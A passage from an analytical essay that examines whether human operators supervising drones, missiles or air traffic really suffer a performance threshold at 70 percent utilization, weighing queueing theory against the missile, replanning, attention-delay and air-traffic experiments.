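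Taking short tasks first reduces the average wait. For 20-second exponential tasks at 80 percent utilization, the mean wait falls from 80 to about 38 seconds. But long tasks wait longer, and these could include the most difficult decisions.

People seem to do some of this without instruction. In *What's in a Queue?*, Kagan (2026) gave online participants small, medium and large grocery orders to assemble. After a new order arrived, participants were more than twice as likely to pick out an easy one. In a later experiment, participants who were required to fill easy orders first had an error rate about 30 percent lower than those who chose their own sequence or worked in order of arrival. Filling grocery orders is very different from supervising drones, but the result suggests that the sequence of work can affect quality as well as delay.

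### Operators who speed up or slow down

The most doubtful assumption for human operators is that service time stays the same however busy they are. Kagan's participants completed orders about 20 percent faster just after a new one arrived. If an operator at 70 percent utilization could cut the mean service time from 20 to 16 seconds, utilization would fall to 56 percent and the mean wait would fall from 47 to 20 seconds.

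That gain may not last. When Kagan hid the queue and the arrival alerts from some participants, their overall speed hardly changed, which suggests that slower work in quiet periods offset the bursts of speed. Faster work can also be less careful. Kagan cites a model by Hopp and colleagues in which workers decide when a job is finished and may lower its quality to keep up. A drone operator who skips a check would have a shorter queue and lower utilization, which would look like an improvement in the log.

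Field research that Kagan reviews also finds that people can slow down again under very high loads, perhaps from fatigue. Slowing down affects the wait much more than speeding up does. If the 20-second tasks take 24 seconds instead, utilization rises from 70 to 84 percent and the mean wait rises from 47 to 126 seconds.

Some engineers have built such changes into their models. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) measures workload by recent utilization and makes reaction time depend on it. The model follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, so reaction time is shortest at some intermediate level of utilization and longer on either side. The law gives the curve its general shape, but researchers have to measure people to find the lowest point. The paper also assumes that a poor grasp of the situation delays the start of a task without making the decision worse, so the model couldn't reveal a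 decline in judgement at 70 percent or any other level.

*Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys related work on finding a good rule for when to give the next task to a server whose speed depends on how busy it has recently been. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) proves that a simple rule can keep such a queue under control at the highest arrival rate that any rule could handle. Its model is only loosely inspired by human operators, but it suggests that software could protect an operator by temporarily holding tasks back, which a fixed cap on average utilization doesn't do.

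A slowdown is also the most plausible way for queueing theory to produce a real threshold. Suppose tasks arrive about every 29 seconds and take 20 seconds, so the operator is 70 percent busy. If a long queue flusters the operator and each task then takes 30 seconds, work arrives faster than the operator can finish it. The queue grows, and the operator may stay slow until there is a lull. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) reports similar behaviour in models where servers slow down under load. These models switch between two dominant states instead of changing smoothly.

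In this example the danger begins at 67 percent utilization, measured at the normal speed (20 seconds divided by 30). This is close to the seventy-percent rule only because of the numbers chosen. An operator who slowed from 20 to 25 seconds would be in danger from 80 percent, and one who did not slow down would have no such threshold below 100 percent. To defend 70 percent on these grounds, researchers would need to show that operators' service times increase by about 43 percent when a backlog builds.

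### What limit can the theory justify?

A designer can calculate a defensible limit from how long the tasks take, how much they vary, how they cluster and how long they can wait. The table shows the highest utilization that keeps waits within 60 seconds when tasks average 20 seconds, the supply of tasks is unlimited and the operator takes them in order of arrival.

| Service times and arrivals | Requirement | Highest utilization |
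|---|---|---|
| Constant, arriving singly | Mean wait of 60 seconds | 86% |
| Exponential, arriving singly | Mean wait of 60 seconds | 75% |
| Exponential, arriving in pairs | Mean wait of 60 seconds | 63% |
| Very uneven (c² = 4), arriving singly | Mean wait of 60 seconds | 55% |
| Exponential, arriving in fours | Mean wait of 60 seconds | 38% |
| Exponential, arriving singly | No more than 5% wait over 60 seconds | 35% |

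A limit of 70 percent lies within this range, so it could be right for some systems. It would be too high for a drone that must nearly always get an answer within a minute, and unnecessarily low for uniform tasks that can wait a minute on average. Where requests come in peaks or operators change speed, simulating the mission would be better than relying on any of these formulas.

The limit should also change when the control station changes. If better software halves the mean service time to 10 seconds, and service times are exponentially distributed, the operator can be busy 86 percent of the time, up from 75 percent, with the same tolerable mean wait of 60 seconds. But if the software automates the routine confirmations and leaves the operator only the difficult decisions, the mean service time rises and the limit falls, even though the operator has fewer tasks.

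## What happened to performance in the missile and drone experiments?

The queueing formulas mostly assume that a busy operator works as well as an idle one, so evidence of a human limit at 70 percent has to come from experiments. Authors who cite the rule rely mainly on three, one with cruise missiles and two with drones, and Mary Cummings is an author of all three. In each, the experimenters changed the mission and recorded how busy people became. They did not set utilization directly, which makes it harder to tell whether being busy caused any loss of performance.

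### Redirecting missiles in flight

Unlike older Tomahawk cruise missiles, the Tactical Tomahawk can receive new target coordinates in flight, so someone has to watch the missiles and decide which one to redirect when the battle changes. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, describes a simulation of this job with 42 Navy participants. One screen had a map of the missiles and targets, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a table of the missiles that could still change target and a chat box.

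Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report the main result in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* and credit it to a 2004 publication by Cummings and Guerlain. The 2007 missile paper in Hart's reference list seems to describe the same experiment. Participants controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every two or four minutes. The results chart shows 13 or 14 people for each number of missiles, with the same group sizes at both tempos, so each person probably handled one number of missiles at both tempos.

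Performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The three authors add that "overall task engagement time", presumably meaning utilization, "reached saturation" at 16. They do not say how large the drop was or which statistical test they used. According to Cummings, the overall score combined the speed and accuracy of decisions, so slower responses alone could have lowered it.

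### From 16 missiles to 70 percent

This account compares groups with different numbers of missiles and does not mention 70 percent, but Lee and colleagues describe the result of the missile experiment as a threshold at 70 percent utilization. The simplest way to reconcile the two is that operators with 16 missiles were busy about 70 percent of the time or more, and operators with 12 were less busy. If so, the figure comes from comparing the groups. Neither account describes fitting a curve to find a breakpoint.

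A contrast like this shows only roughly where performance declined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that operators with 12 missiles were busy 55 percent of the time and those with 16 were busy 72 percent. Performance could have begun to fall anywhere between those two levels, or fallen gradually across the whole range. A group with 14 missiles might have produced a different threshold.

Adding missiles keeps the operator busier, and it probably also makes each redirection harder, because the operator has to choose from more missiles that can reach the new target. An operator could therefore make slower or worse decisions with 16 missiles than with 8, even with plenty of time between decisions.

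Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report consistent results at both tempos, with performance dropping at 16 missiles each time. If high utilization were the main cause, the drop should have started at fewer missiles when targets came faster, because halving the time between targets doubles their number and should make operators considerably busier. The results therefore fit a limit on the number of missiles better than a limit on busy time. They aren't conclusive, because three missile counts are too few to reveal a small shift, and dealing with new targets may have been only part of what kept operators busy.

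In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) also express the result as a number of missiles, writing that operators could control up to twelve if the missiles were highly autonomous. This is closer to what the experimenters varied. The 70 percent version is more useful to designers of other systems because it isn't specific to missiles, but it depends on the assumption that the operators' problem was a lack of time.

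### Distracted operators

Performance may have declined because operators with 16 missiles lost situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. In the missile simulation, a superior sent questions through the chat box, such as how long it would be until the last missile hit a certain target. Researchers used the accuracy of the answers to measure situation awareness, and the response time to measure how much attention the operator had to spare.

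The published accounts disagree about what these questions showed. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write that situation awareness was significantly worse with 16 missiles. In 2004, Cummings reported no significant difference in situation awareness between workload levels in the same simulation. The two statements may refer to different measures or comparisons. Until someone resolves the disagreement, lost situation awareness is only a possible explanation for the missile result.

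Cummings suggests that the questions may not have been sensitive enough, or that the chat box itself distracted people from the missiles. Participants were told repeatedly that answering messages was the least important task, but many answered all their messages before turning to an urgent missile. Cummings classed a participant as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile.

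Chatty participants had lower overall scores. The correlation was −0.29, so chattiness accounted for about 8.5 percent of the variation in scores. The reported p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship, was 0.008. For a correlation of this size, a p-value that low would normally require about 82 observations, or two for each of 41 people, so the analysis seems to have treated two sessions by the same person as independent. That would make the result look more certain than it is. Chattiness still predicted lower scores when Cummings included the other main variables, but Cummings calls the analysis exploratory.

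If the finding holds, it shows a practical problem with counting all tasks alike as busy time. A 70 percent cap would not stop an operator from answering routine messages while a missile needs a new target, although managing messages better might.

Cummings also reviews laboratory work by Gopher and colleagues, in which people responded more slowly and less accurately when they switched tasks. Even reconsidering whether to switch hurt performance. The missile study did not measure this effect separately. It could have contributed to the chatty participants' lower scores, but so could their late start on the missiles.

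### Replanning every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often automation should ask an operator to consider a new plan. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes the method of the same experiment in detail. One person supervised a drone helicopter, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The mission was to find, track and destroy targets, as in Hart's simulation.

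Planning software divided the tasks among the vehicles and could produce an improved schedule about every ten seconds. The experimenters held these schedules back and used a green button and a sound to alert the operator every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The operator could then compare the new schedule with the current one and accept it, change it or reject it. Operators could also open the comparison screen without an alert.

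Thirty-one people took part. After about half an hour of training, each completed three ten-minute sessions, one at each interval, in varying order. A session had about 20, 13 or 5 alerts, depending on the interval. The researchers counted busy time as Hart did, leaving out monitoring.

Cummings, Clare and Hart conclude that rapid replanning can cause high workload and, in the end, poorer system performance. Their summary of the findings does not give a level of utilization at which this happens. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, attributes the effect to the rate of replanning "by the human operator". The experimenters controlled the alerts, but the participants decided how often to replan, so rapid replanning is not quite the same as frequent alerts.

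Many participants ignored the schedule of alerts. In a statistical grouping, only nine were "consenters", who reviewed plans at the requested times. The other 22 ignored the requests or followed them only some of the time. Clare reports that consenters had significantly higher performance and lower workload.

The nine "consenters" were less compliant than the name suggests. They agreed with the software on when to look at a plan, but they changed roughly a third of the plans it offered. The experiment therefore suggests that operators who let the software decide when to replan, and then used their own judgement about the plan, were less busy and got better results. It doesn't show that operators do best when they approve whatever the software proposes.

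### Did busy time cause the poorer results?

The participants sorted themselves into these groups, so the groups differed in other ways. Consenters had more video game experience than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes toward unmanned vehicles. Any of these differences might affect performance directly.

Distrust of the software could explain both the extra work and the poorer results. Clare reports that about 35 percent of participants found the planner frustrating, and some complained that its priorities differed from theirs. These operators may keep opening the comparison screen to correct the plan. This self-imposed utilization could hurt the mission by repeatedly giving the vehicles new instructions, even if the operator never feels overloaded. A cap on required work would then not help much, because the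 operator needs better information about what the planner is doing or more influence over its priorities.

Cummings, How and colleagues analysed the nine consenters separately and found that they were busy 44 percent of the time on average, with a reported spread of 7 percentage points. Utilization did not differ significantly between the three alert intervals (F(2, 24) = 2.82, p = 0.080). Alert interval accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in utilization left after other factors are set aside, based on the published figures. With only nine people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

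Their performance did vary with the interval, at least in searching:

| Outcome for the nine consenters | 30 seconds compared with 120 | 45 seconds compared with 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Less at 30 seconds (p = 0.002) | No significant difference (p = 0.355) |
| Targets found | Fewer at 30 seconds (p = 0.046) | No significant difference (p = 0.891) |

Performance was worse with the most frequent alerts, even though the operators who received them were far below 70 percent utilization on average. People may begin to struggle well before 70 percent, but the way the software worked could also explain the result. The vehicles searched between assigned tasks and received new tasks only when the operator approved a plan, so longer intervals between plans gave them more time to search.

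A second part of the experiment supports this explanation. One "perfectly obedient" operator completed 27 sessions, approving every plan without changes, usually within half a second. This operator can hardly have been overloaded, yet the area searched also increased as the interval grew. The planner itself therefore probably caused some of the harm from frequent alerts. How much is unclear, because a test that combined the nine consenters with the obedient operator showed no significant overall effect of the interval on area searched or targets found.

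The same comparison gives a reason not to treat busy time as harmful in itself. The consenters spent time adjusting plans and sending vehicles to neglected areas, and they found up to 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator (F(1, 24) = 17.8, p < 0.001) and searched up to 30 percent more area. Their extra effort made no measurable difference in destroying hostile targets, a task that followed simple rules. One person provided all the obedient sessions, so the comparison is better evidence about the planner working alone than about obedient people in general.

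What counts as better performance also depends on the mission. In a follow-up experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) let operators adjust how often they received alerts. Most did, and they tended to settle on particular intervals regardless of the interval they started with. With more replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. A commander who cared mostly about destroying targets might therefore accept a rate of replanning that another would consider harmful.

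Lee and colleagues treat the 2010 replanning experiment as another instance of the 70 percent effect. The results Cummings and the other researchers describe support a looser claim, that people who replanned often were busier and did worse. Cummings, How and colleagues note only that the nine consenters' 44 percent is well below the threshold. They cite Schmidt's 1978 paper and a 2010 book chapter by Cummings and Nehme for the threshold. They cite the replanning paper only for other points, which suggests that they did not regard it as the source of the threshold.

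### Drones that wait because nobody has noticed them

The third experiment measured something more specific than overall performance. A drone that needs help may wait because the operator is dealing with another drone, which is the kind of wait that queueing theory describes. It may also wait because the operator hasn't realised that it needs anything. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Cummings supervised, follows earlier work in dividing the total into three parts:

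total wait = waits during interaction + waits in the queue + waits from lost situation awareness

The first part is the time an operator who has turned to a vehicle spends working out what it is doing and what to do about it. The third part is late noticing. Nehme reports that Cummings and Mitchell had already shown that late noticing can account for the largest part of vehicles' waiting time. If that is common, a limit calculated from queueing alone would be too high.

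Donmez and colleagues, including Nehme, developed this idea and renamed the third part "wait times due to operator attention inefficiencies". The new name is more cautious because a log can record that a drone waited but not what the operator understood. In their experiment, 74 participants supervised simulated vehicles of different types. Waits caused by inattention were significantly associated with utilization and were longer when utilization was high.

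This is the most direct evidence in the three experiments that busy people become slower to respond, beyond the delay that any queue would produce. The way researchers calculate utilization is unlikely to explain the result, because slow noticing tends to lower utilization. Suppose a drone flies for 60 seconds between requests and each request takes 25 seconds to handle. If the operator notices at once, they are busy for 25 of every 85 seconds, or 29 percent of the time. If noticing takes 8 seconds, the cycle lasts 93 seconds and utilization falls to 27 percent. All else being equal, participants who were slow to notice should therefore have looked slightly less busy, yet the waits were longer at high utilization.

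The association is limited evidence about attention. An operator may notice a waiting drone but choose to check the map first, and the log would probably record the same delay as if the operator had never seen the drone. Participants who struggled with the interface might also be both busier and slower to respond. To separate these causes, researchers would need to assign people to different levels of utilization, or perhaps track where they look.

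### What the relation added to the simulation

Donmez and colleagues used the association to improve a computer simulation of an operator and several vehicles. Nehme's thesis describes an earlier version, which generates events such as a drone reaching a place where the operator must examine an image. The simulation handles one event at a time and draws each event's duration from a distribution that matches the experimental data. In the online test that Nehme used, examining an image took about 25 seconds, while changing a route or avoiding a threat took about 3 seconds.

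In a simulation without inattention, a drone that needs help gets it as soon as the operator is free. When the simulation includes inattention, it calculates the operator's utilization as the mission proceeds and uses it to look up an extra delay before the operator responds. Drones therefore wait longer for a busier operator, both because the queue is longer and because the operator is slower to notice that they need help.

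Leaving out the second kind of delay would tend to make the simulated vehicles too productive. In the example with one drone, an operator who notices at once can handle about 14 requests in 20 minutes, compared with 13 for one who takes 8 seconds to notice. This small difference could grow in a larger team, because the waiting time depends on how busy all the vehicles together keep the operator. Donmez and colleagues found that adding the relation made the simulation reproduce their data more accurately and gave better predictions for teams with other combinations of vehicles.

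The predictions are more persuasive than the closer match to existing data, since a model with an extra adjustable part will nearly always match existing data better. For example, Nehme's thesis uses results from an earlier experiment in which people directed two, four, six or eight simulated ground vehicles in an eight-minute search-and-rescue mission. Only some participants had software that helped with decisions. Nehme ran the simulation with different versions of the delay curve and chose the height of one version to minimize the errors in predicted score and utilization, which gave it an advantage over a version with no delay.

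The model still did fairly well overall. For participants with decision support, the predicted scores fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the real ones at every team size. So did the predicted utilization, except with two vehicles, where it was too low. Without decision support, the model missed the real utilization for teams of two and four. Nehme thinks the curve penalised low utilization too heavily, because people with few vehicles found extra things to do.

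The rescue experiment also shows that performance can stop improving without getting worse. Scores and utilization both rose as the team grew from two vehicles to six, but neither rose significantly from six to eight. A designer could reasonably decide that the seventh and eighth vehicles were not worth buying, but this result does not show that busy operators do significantly worse.

### Does the curve have a step near 70 percent?

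Donmez and colleagues report that waits are longer at high utilization. In describing that result, they do not say that the waits suddenly increase at 70 percent or any other level. Nehme's earlier version was a U-shaped curve, with longer delays for operators who had either very much or very little to do. (Hart's four-hour study examined the second group.)

In the simplest version, the delay grows with the square of the distance from 50 percent utilization. If the delay is 0.25 units at 100 percent, it is 0.01 at 60 percent, 0.04 at 70 percent and 0.09 at 80 percent. Between 69 and 71 percent, it rises from 0.036 to 0.044. The curve steepens steadily, much like the queueing curve, and has no sudden jump.

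Another version does have a boundary at 70 percent. It adds no delay between 30 and 70 percent utilization, and outside that range its scale is nine times as large as the simple curve's. Nehme describes fitting only the curve's height to the data. The centre of the curve and the width of the flat part appear as settings, so the boundary at 70 percent seems to be an assumption. Reproducing an experiment well with this model doesn't show that operators' attention changes at 70 percent, because a boundary at 65 or 75 percent might have worked just as well.

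For the threshold, Cummings, How and colleagues cite a book chapter by Cummings and Nehme that, according to its title, is about modelling the impact of workload. If the chapter uses a curve like this one, the 70 percent figure may be an assumption of the model that was then reported as a finding. The chapter could equally contain separate experimental evidence, so this circularity is only a possibility to check.

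Average performance would also tend to change gradually, because people at the same utilization differ, and averaging can hide sudden changes that happen at different levels for different people. Nehme's simulation leaves out these differences by giving every operator the mean delay for their level of utilization, so its waits varied less than those of the real participants.

### Busy time that the log misses

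Switching between vehicles takes time because the operator has to recall what each one was doing. Nehme cites research by Rogers and Monsell (1995) in which people lost time even when they switched between simple tasks. Other studies that Nehme reviews found that this delay is unavoidable when one person controls several vehicles and can be substantial. The delay may be longer when the vehicles are of different kinds, because the operator also has to switch between kinds of work.

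In Nehme's model, the time an operator spends deciding what to do with a vehicle counts toward utilization. But when a drone in the online test needed a new destination, the participant had to think about where to send it before clicking anything. If the participant did something else in the meantime, Nehme could not tell when the thinking had started. The utilization calculated from the experimental log therefore left out decision time, although the simulation could include an estimate of it.

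When Nehme included the estimate, the simulated operator's utilization approached 100 percent as the number of vehicles increased. Without it, an operator with no time to spare can appear well below 100 percent busy. If thinking and switching take up 20 percent of the operator's time and the log records none of it, an operator who is busy 90 percent of the time will have a recorded utilization of 70 percent.

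Unrecorded decision time could help explain why performance might suffer even when operators seem to be free for almost a third of the mission. It could also explain what Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan meant when they wrote that engagement time reached saturation with 16 missiles, if the recorded time stopped rising before it reached 100 percent. But the amount of unrecorded time depends on the task and the software, so a limit found this way would not apply to an interface that records decision time more completely.

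## Is there a threshold, or does performance decline steadily?

The missile and drone experiments compared only a few numbers of vehicles or rates of alerts, so their results fit a steady decline about as well as a sudden change near 70 percent. Better evidence comes from an experiment that measured errors at 33 levels of utilization, from about 33 to 90 percent. Errors rose slowly and roughly linearly with utilization. But the participants were students doing a simplified task, and the published analysis does not include a direct test for a breakpoint.

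### What a convincing test would need

Experimenters would have to assign utilization levels instead of only observing them. Software can do this by controlling when tasks arrive. Each participant could work at every level from 50 to 90 percent, in five-point steps and in random order, with tasks of equal difficulty.

The analyst would then fit competing models to the errors. The simplest is a straight line, in which errors rise by the same amount for every extra point of utilization. A two-slope model adds a term that stays at zero until utilization passes the breakpoint:

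error = a + bu + d × max(0, u − k)

Here u is utilization as a fraction and k is the breakpoint. Errors rise at rate b below k and at rate b + d above it, so if d is zero the model is a straight line. The analyst should estimate k from the data instead of setting it to 0.70, and should report which other values fit nearly as well. An estimate of 0.70 would be weak support for the rule if any value from 0.50 to 0.90 fit about equally well.

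The two-slope model needs to predict better than both a straight line and a smooth curve, preferably for participants whose data the analyst did not use for fitting. The comparison with a curve is needed because one like the curve for queueing delay would also beat a straight line, despite having no breakpoint. An analyst who tries 40 positions for k and keeps the best one will also nearly always find some change of slope by chance. To allow for this, the analyst can generate many artificial data sets from a straight line, search each in the same way, and count how often a bend of the same size turns up.

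### Errors at 33 levels of utilization

Lee and colleagues recruited 28 students at the University of Pittsburgh with no air traffic control experience and gave them five minutes of practice. Aircraft crossed the screen in straight lines. When an aircraft needed a decision, it appeared in magenta, and the participant had one chance to slow it by 10 knots, speed it up by 10 knots or leave it alone. At least one option always kept it clear of the other aircraft. Participants made an error if they chose a speed that led to a conflict or decided too late to prevent one.

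During work periods, a new aircraft appeared as soon as the participant had dealt with the last one, and none appeared during breaks. Breaks lasted 7.5 to 30 seconds, and longer work periods followed longer breaks, so that participants worked for about 90 percent of each cycle. Each participant did three sessions of up to 20 minutes.

The researchers calculated utilization from the start of the latest break. A participant who took a 30-second break reached 50 percent after 30 seconds of work and 70 percent after 70 seconds. A participant who took a 7.5-second break reached 70 percent after only 17.5 seconds of work.

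| Break | Work period | Work needed to reach 70% utilization | Average error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds | 75 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 0.328 |
| 15 seconds | 135 seconds | 35 seconds | 0.336 |
| 22.5 seconds | 195 seconds | 52.5 seconds | 0.347 |
| 30 seconds | 240 seconds | 70 seconds | 0.340 |

The four kinds of cycle produced similar numbers of errors (p = 0.853). Within the cycles, errors rose with utilization, and the fitted line was:

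error probability = 0.235 + 0.136u

This gives an error probability of about 0.28 at 33 percent utilization, 0.33 at 70 percent and 0.36 at 90 percent. Ten more points of utilization add about 1.4 errors per 100 decisions, whether the operator goes from 40 to 50 percent or from 70 to 80. The slope was statistically significant (t(2671) = 3.932, p < 0.001), but these figures imply that utilization accounted for only about 0.6 percent of the variation in errors. Chance and differences between participants and between aircraft probably explain most of the rest.

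The result is evidence against a sharp drop in performance at 70 percent in this task, because the fitted error probability rises by less than 8 percentage points over the whole range. The slope could still become steeper at 70 percent. If it doubled there and the error probabilities at 33 and 90 percent stayed the same, the probability at 70 percent would be 0.317 instead of 0.330, a difference that is easy to miss without testing for it. Lee and colleagues do not report fitting a two-slope model.

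Another problem is that utilization in this experiment rose with every second since the last break, so errors may have increased because the benefit of the break was wearing off. The screen may also have been emptier just after a break, which would have made the first decisions easier. The different break lengths could help separate some of these effects, because a participant who had worked for 30 seconds was at 80 percent utilization after the shortest break but 50 percent after the longest. An analysis that included both working time and utilization could show which mattered more, but the published regression includes only utilization.

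The participants also got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong even at the lowest utilization. Professional controllers make far fewer mistakes, and they might keep errors close to zero over a wide range of utilization before their error rate rises. A linear decline in beginners' performance is therefore poor evidence about whether experts have a threshold.

### Seventy percent over what period?

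The three missions below each contain 14 minutes of work in 20 minutes, like the earlier example with one long break or two shorter ones, but their percentages of busy time differ when averaged over shorter windows.

| Pattern of work | Whole mission | Busiest five minutes | Busiest minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes of work, then a 6-minute break | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 70 seconds of work and a 30-second break, 12 times | 70% | 70% | 100% |
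| 35 seconds of work and a 15-second break, 24 times | 70% | 70% | 75% |

Operator busy time stays within the 70 percent limit in all three missions when measured over 20 minutes. It exceeds 70 percent in at least one five-minute period of the first mission, and in at least one minute of every mission.

In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler (2025) simulated a remote pilot who makes radio calls to air traffic controllers on behalf of air taxis near San Francisco. In one 30-minute run with 12 aircraft, the pilot was busy 79.7 percent of the time and at one point had 690 seconds of calls without a pause. In a run with four aircraft, the pilot was busy only 26.9 percent of the time, and the longest unbroken stretch was 59 seconds, but the pilot was still busy for about 98 percent of the busiest minute. A designer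 who applied a 70 percent limit to every minute would have to reject the four-aircraft mission, even though the pilot was idle for almost three-quarters of it. Saephan and Sadler suggest that the longest stretch of continuous work may affect errors separately from average busy time.

The right window for measuring busy time depends on how long its effects last. A designer needs to watch the hourly average if the effects build up over an hour, but only the last minute or two if they disappear during a 15-second pause. The Pittsburgh results favour the short window. Errors did not increase significantly as a session went on (p = 0.27), and the type of cycle made no significant difference to the one after it. *Cumulative vs. local models of operator utilization* (Lee, Kolling and colleagues, 2011) also found no effect of cycle length or position on how quickly participants responded, and concluded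 that the effects of utilization are "strictly local".

That conclusion probably doesn't extend to a long shift, because the sessions lasted 20 minutes at most. Every cycle also ended at about 90 percent utilization, so the Pittsburgh experiment compared what happens after hard periods of different lengths, but not what happens after a hard period versus an easy one.

More recent work suggests that some effects do carry over from one task to the next. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. They tended to rate a clip of a given size as more demanding if the previous clip had two more drones than if it had the same number, although their accuracy was much the same. This effect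 disappeared with changes of eight drones or more, but accuracy tended to be lower after an increase and higher after a decrease. The differences were modest, and the experiment did not measure utilization.

Workload can also change too fast for any of these windows to capture. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues note that an operator's workload can swing between overload and neglect within seconds. They measured spare capacity every few seconds by having people respond to a simple signal while they worked. A five-minute average would hide most of the changes this kind of measure is meant to detect.

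### Busy because they are struggling

In many experiments, utilization depends partly on how well the participant works. A person who finds the software confusing takes longer on each task and may also make more mistakes. That person will appear in the data as a busy operator who performs badly, even if being busy did not hurt their performance.

This can create a threshold where none exists. Suppose six operators each have 28 tasks in a 20-minute mission. Three understand the system well, work fairly quickly and get one decision in 14 wrong. The other three don't understand it, work slowly and get one in four wrong. These error rates stay the same however busy the operators are.

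| Time per task | Wrong decisions | Utilization with 28 tasks | Utilization with 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 1 in 14 | 51% | 37% |
| 25 seconds | 1 in 14 | 58% | 42% |
| 28 seconds | 1 in 14 | 65% | 47% |
| 32 seconds | 1 in 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 34 seconds | 1 in 4 | 79% | 57% |
| 36 seconds | 1 in 4 | 84% | 60% |

With 28 tasks, errors more than triple between 65 and 75 percent utilization, which is consistent with the seventy-percent rule. With 20 tasks, the threshold for the same people is about 50 percent. Capping busy time would not improve anyone's decisions in either case, but training might.

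Mistakes can also create work. If each of a slow operator's seven errors takes 30 seconds to correct, the corrections add 17.5 percentage points to that operator's utilization. This makes it even harder to tell whether high utilization causes errors or results from them.

The Pittsburgh experiment largely avoids this problem because the software controlled when participants worked and rested. A slow participant handled fewer aircraft during a work period but had the same utilization as a fast one.

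*Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes another experiment in which the load did not depend on the operator's speed. Remote operators helped automated vehicles past road works, with one to four requests at the same time. They did best with one request. With four, they left requests unattended for longest on average and differed most from one another. Operators generally left requests unattended for less time when they planned a path for the vehicle, while a trajectory-based method was especially demanding once they had more than one vehicle.

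The experimenters chose the number of requests, so slow operators cannot have caused the difference between one request and four. But much of the extra delay may be queueing, and the four levels of demand do not show a breakpoint in utilization.

### What happens when time runs out

If performance means finishing the work, there must be a threshold, because an operator who has 25 minutes of tasks in a 20-minute mission will either leave some undone or do them differently.

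In an experiment on time pressure, operators first did a standard task at their own pace to establish a baseline time. The experimenters then allowed them 80, 60, 50, 40 and finally 30 percent of that time. The operators cut the time they spent on each part of the task by about 20 percent but got no faster after that. Their errors stayed constant in all conditions.

If a task has ten parts that normally take 10 seconds each, an operator working at 8 seconds per part can just finish in 80 seconds, or 80 percent of the baseline. With 50 seconds, the same operator completes six parts, and with 30 seconds only three. A chart of completed work would have a clear breakpoint at 80 percent of the baseline time, but a chart of errors would be flat.

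This result weakens the assumption that overloaded people necessarily start making bad decisions. They may instead maintain the quality of their decisions and do less. For someone supervising drones, that could still be disastrous if the part left undone was urgent. The result is not evidence about 70 percent utilization, because even the mildest time limit left the operators with no time to spare.

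How much people can speed up also depends on the task. Saephan and Sadler measured real radio calls by 12 pilots in an earlier simulation. The average call took 14.6 seconds when a pilot had four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with 12, a reduction of only 7 percent. Requests for departure became 16 percent shorter, but brief reports that an aircraft had left a zone hardly changed. A conversation with a controller has a fixed form and depends on someone else's replies, so pilots can't shorten it much.

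### When workload seems to rise suddenly

Controllers often describe something closer to a threshold. In Lee, Mercer and colleagues (2005), *A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density*, four current or retired controllers tested how much simulated traffic they could manage. (The lead author is Paul Lee of NASA, not the Lee who led the Pittsburgh work.) In one sector, traffic averaged about 17 aircraft when the controllers called the workload moderate, 20 when they called it the maximum and 23 when they called it unmanageable. They agreed that traffic becomes unmanageable when they lose their mental picture of it. During training, one controller was startled by an aircraft they had not noticed until it was heading for another in the middle of the sector.

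The NASA researchers also compared curves using data from a related study, in which controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes. Ratings stayed low up to 16 aircraft and then climbed steeply until there were 22. An S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line or an exponential curve.

This is the right kind of comparison, but it measures how busy the controllers felt, not how many errors they made. Part of the S shape may also come from the rating scale, because ratings have to level off as they approach 1 or 7. The number of aircraft is also not a measure of busy time. Controllers have to keep every aircraft apart from every other, and 16 aircraft make 120 pairs, while 22 make 231. The demands of the job could therefore nearly double over the range where the ratings climbed, without any sudden change in the controller.

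Workload appears to rise more smoothly when it is compared with a measure closer to busy time. Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021) compared controllers' workload ratings with the frequency and length of their radio calls. The ratings followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, so felt workload rose roughly in proportion to time spent on the radio. If both results are right, workload may rise suddenly with traffic because the amount of work does, rather than because controllers reach a limit at a certain level of utilization.

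One of the NASA controllers also did fewer monitoring tasks, such as displaying an aircraft's planned route, when traffic became unmanageable. If operators commonly stop checking under pressure, errors could rise sharply while logged busy time hardly changes.

### Do people have their own breaking points?

In *Detection of Operator Performance Breakdown as an Automation Triggering Mechanism*, Yoo, Lee and Landry tried to push people until they could no longer cope. Fifteen participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they also watched warning lights and managed fuel levels. The joystick task became harder every two minutes, in nine steps, while the other tasks stayed the same. Participants said aloud when they felt their performance had broken down.

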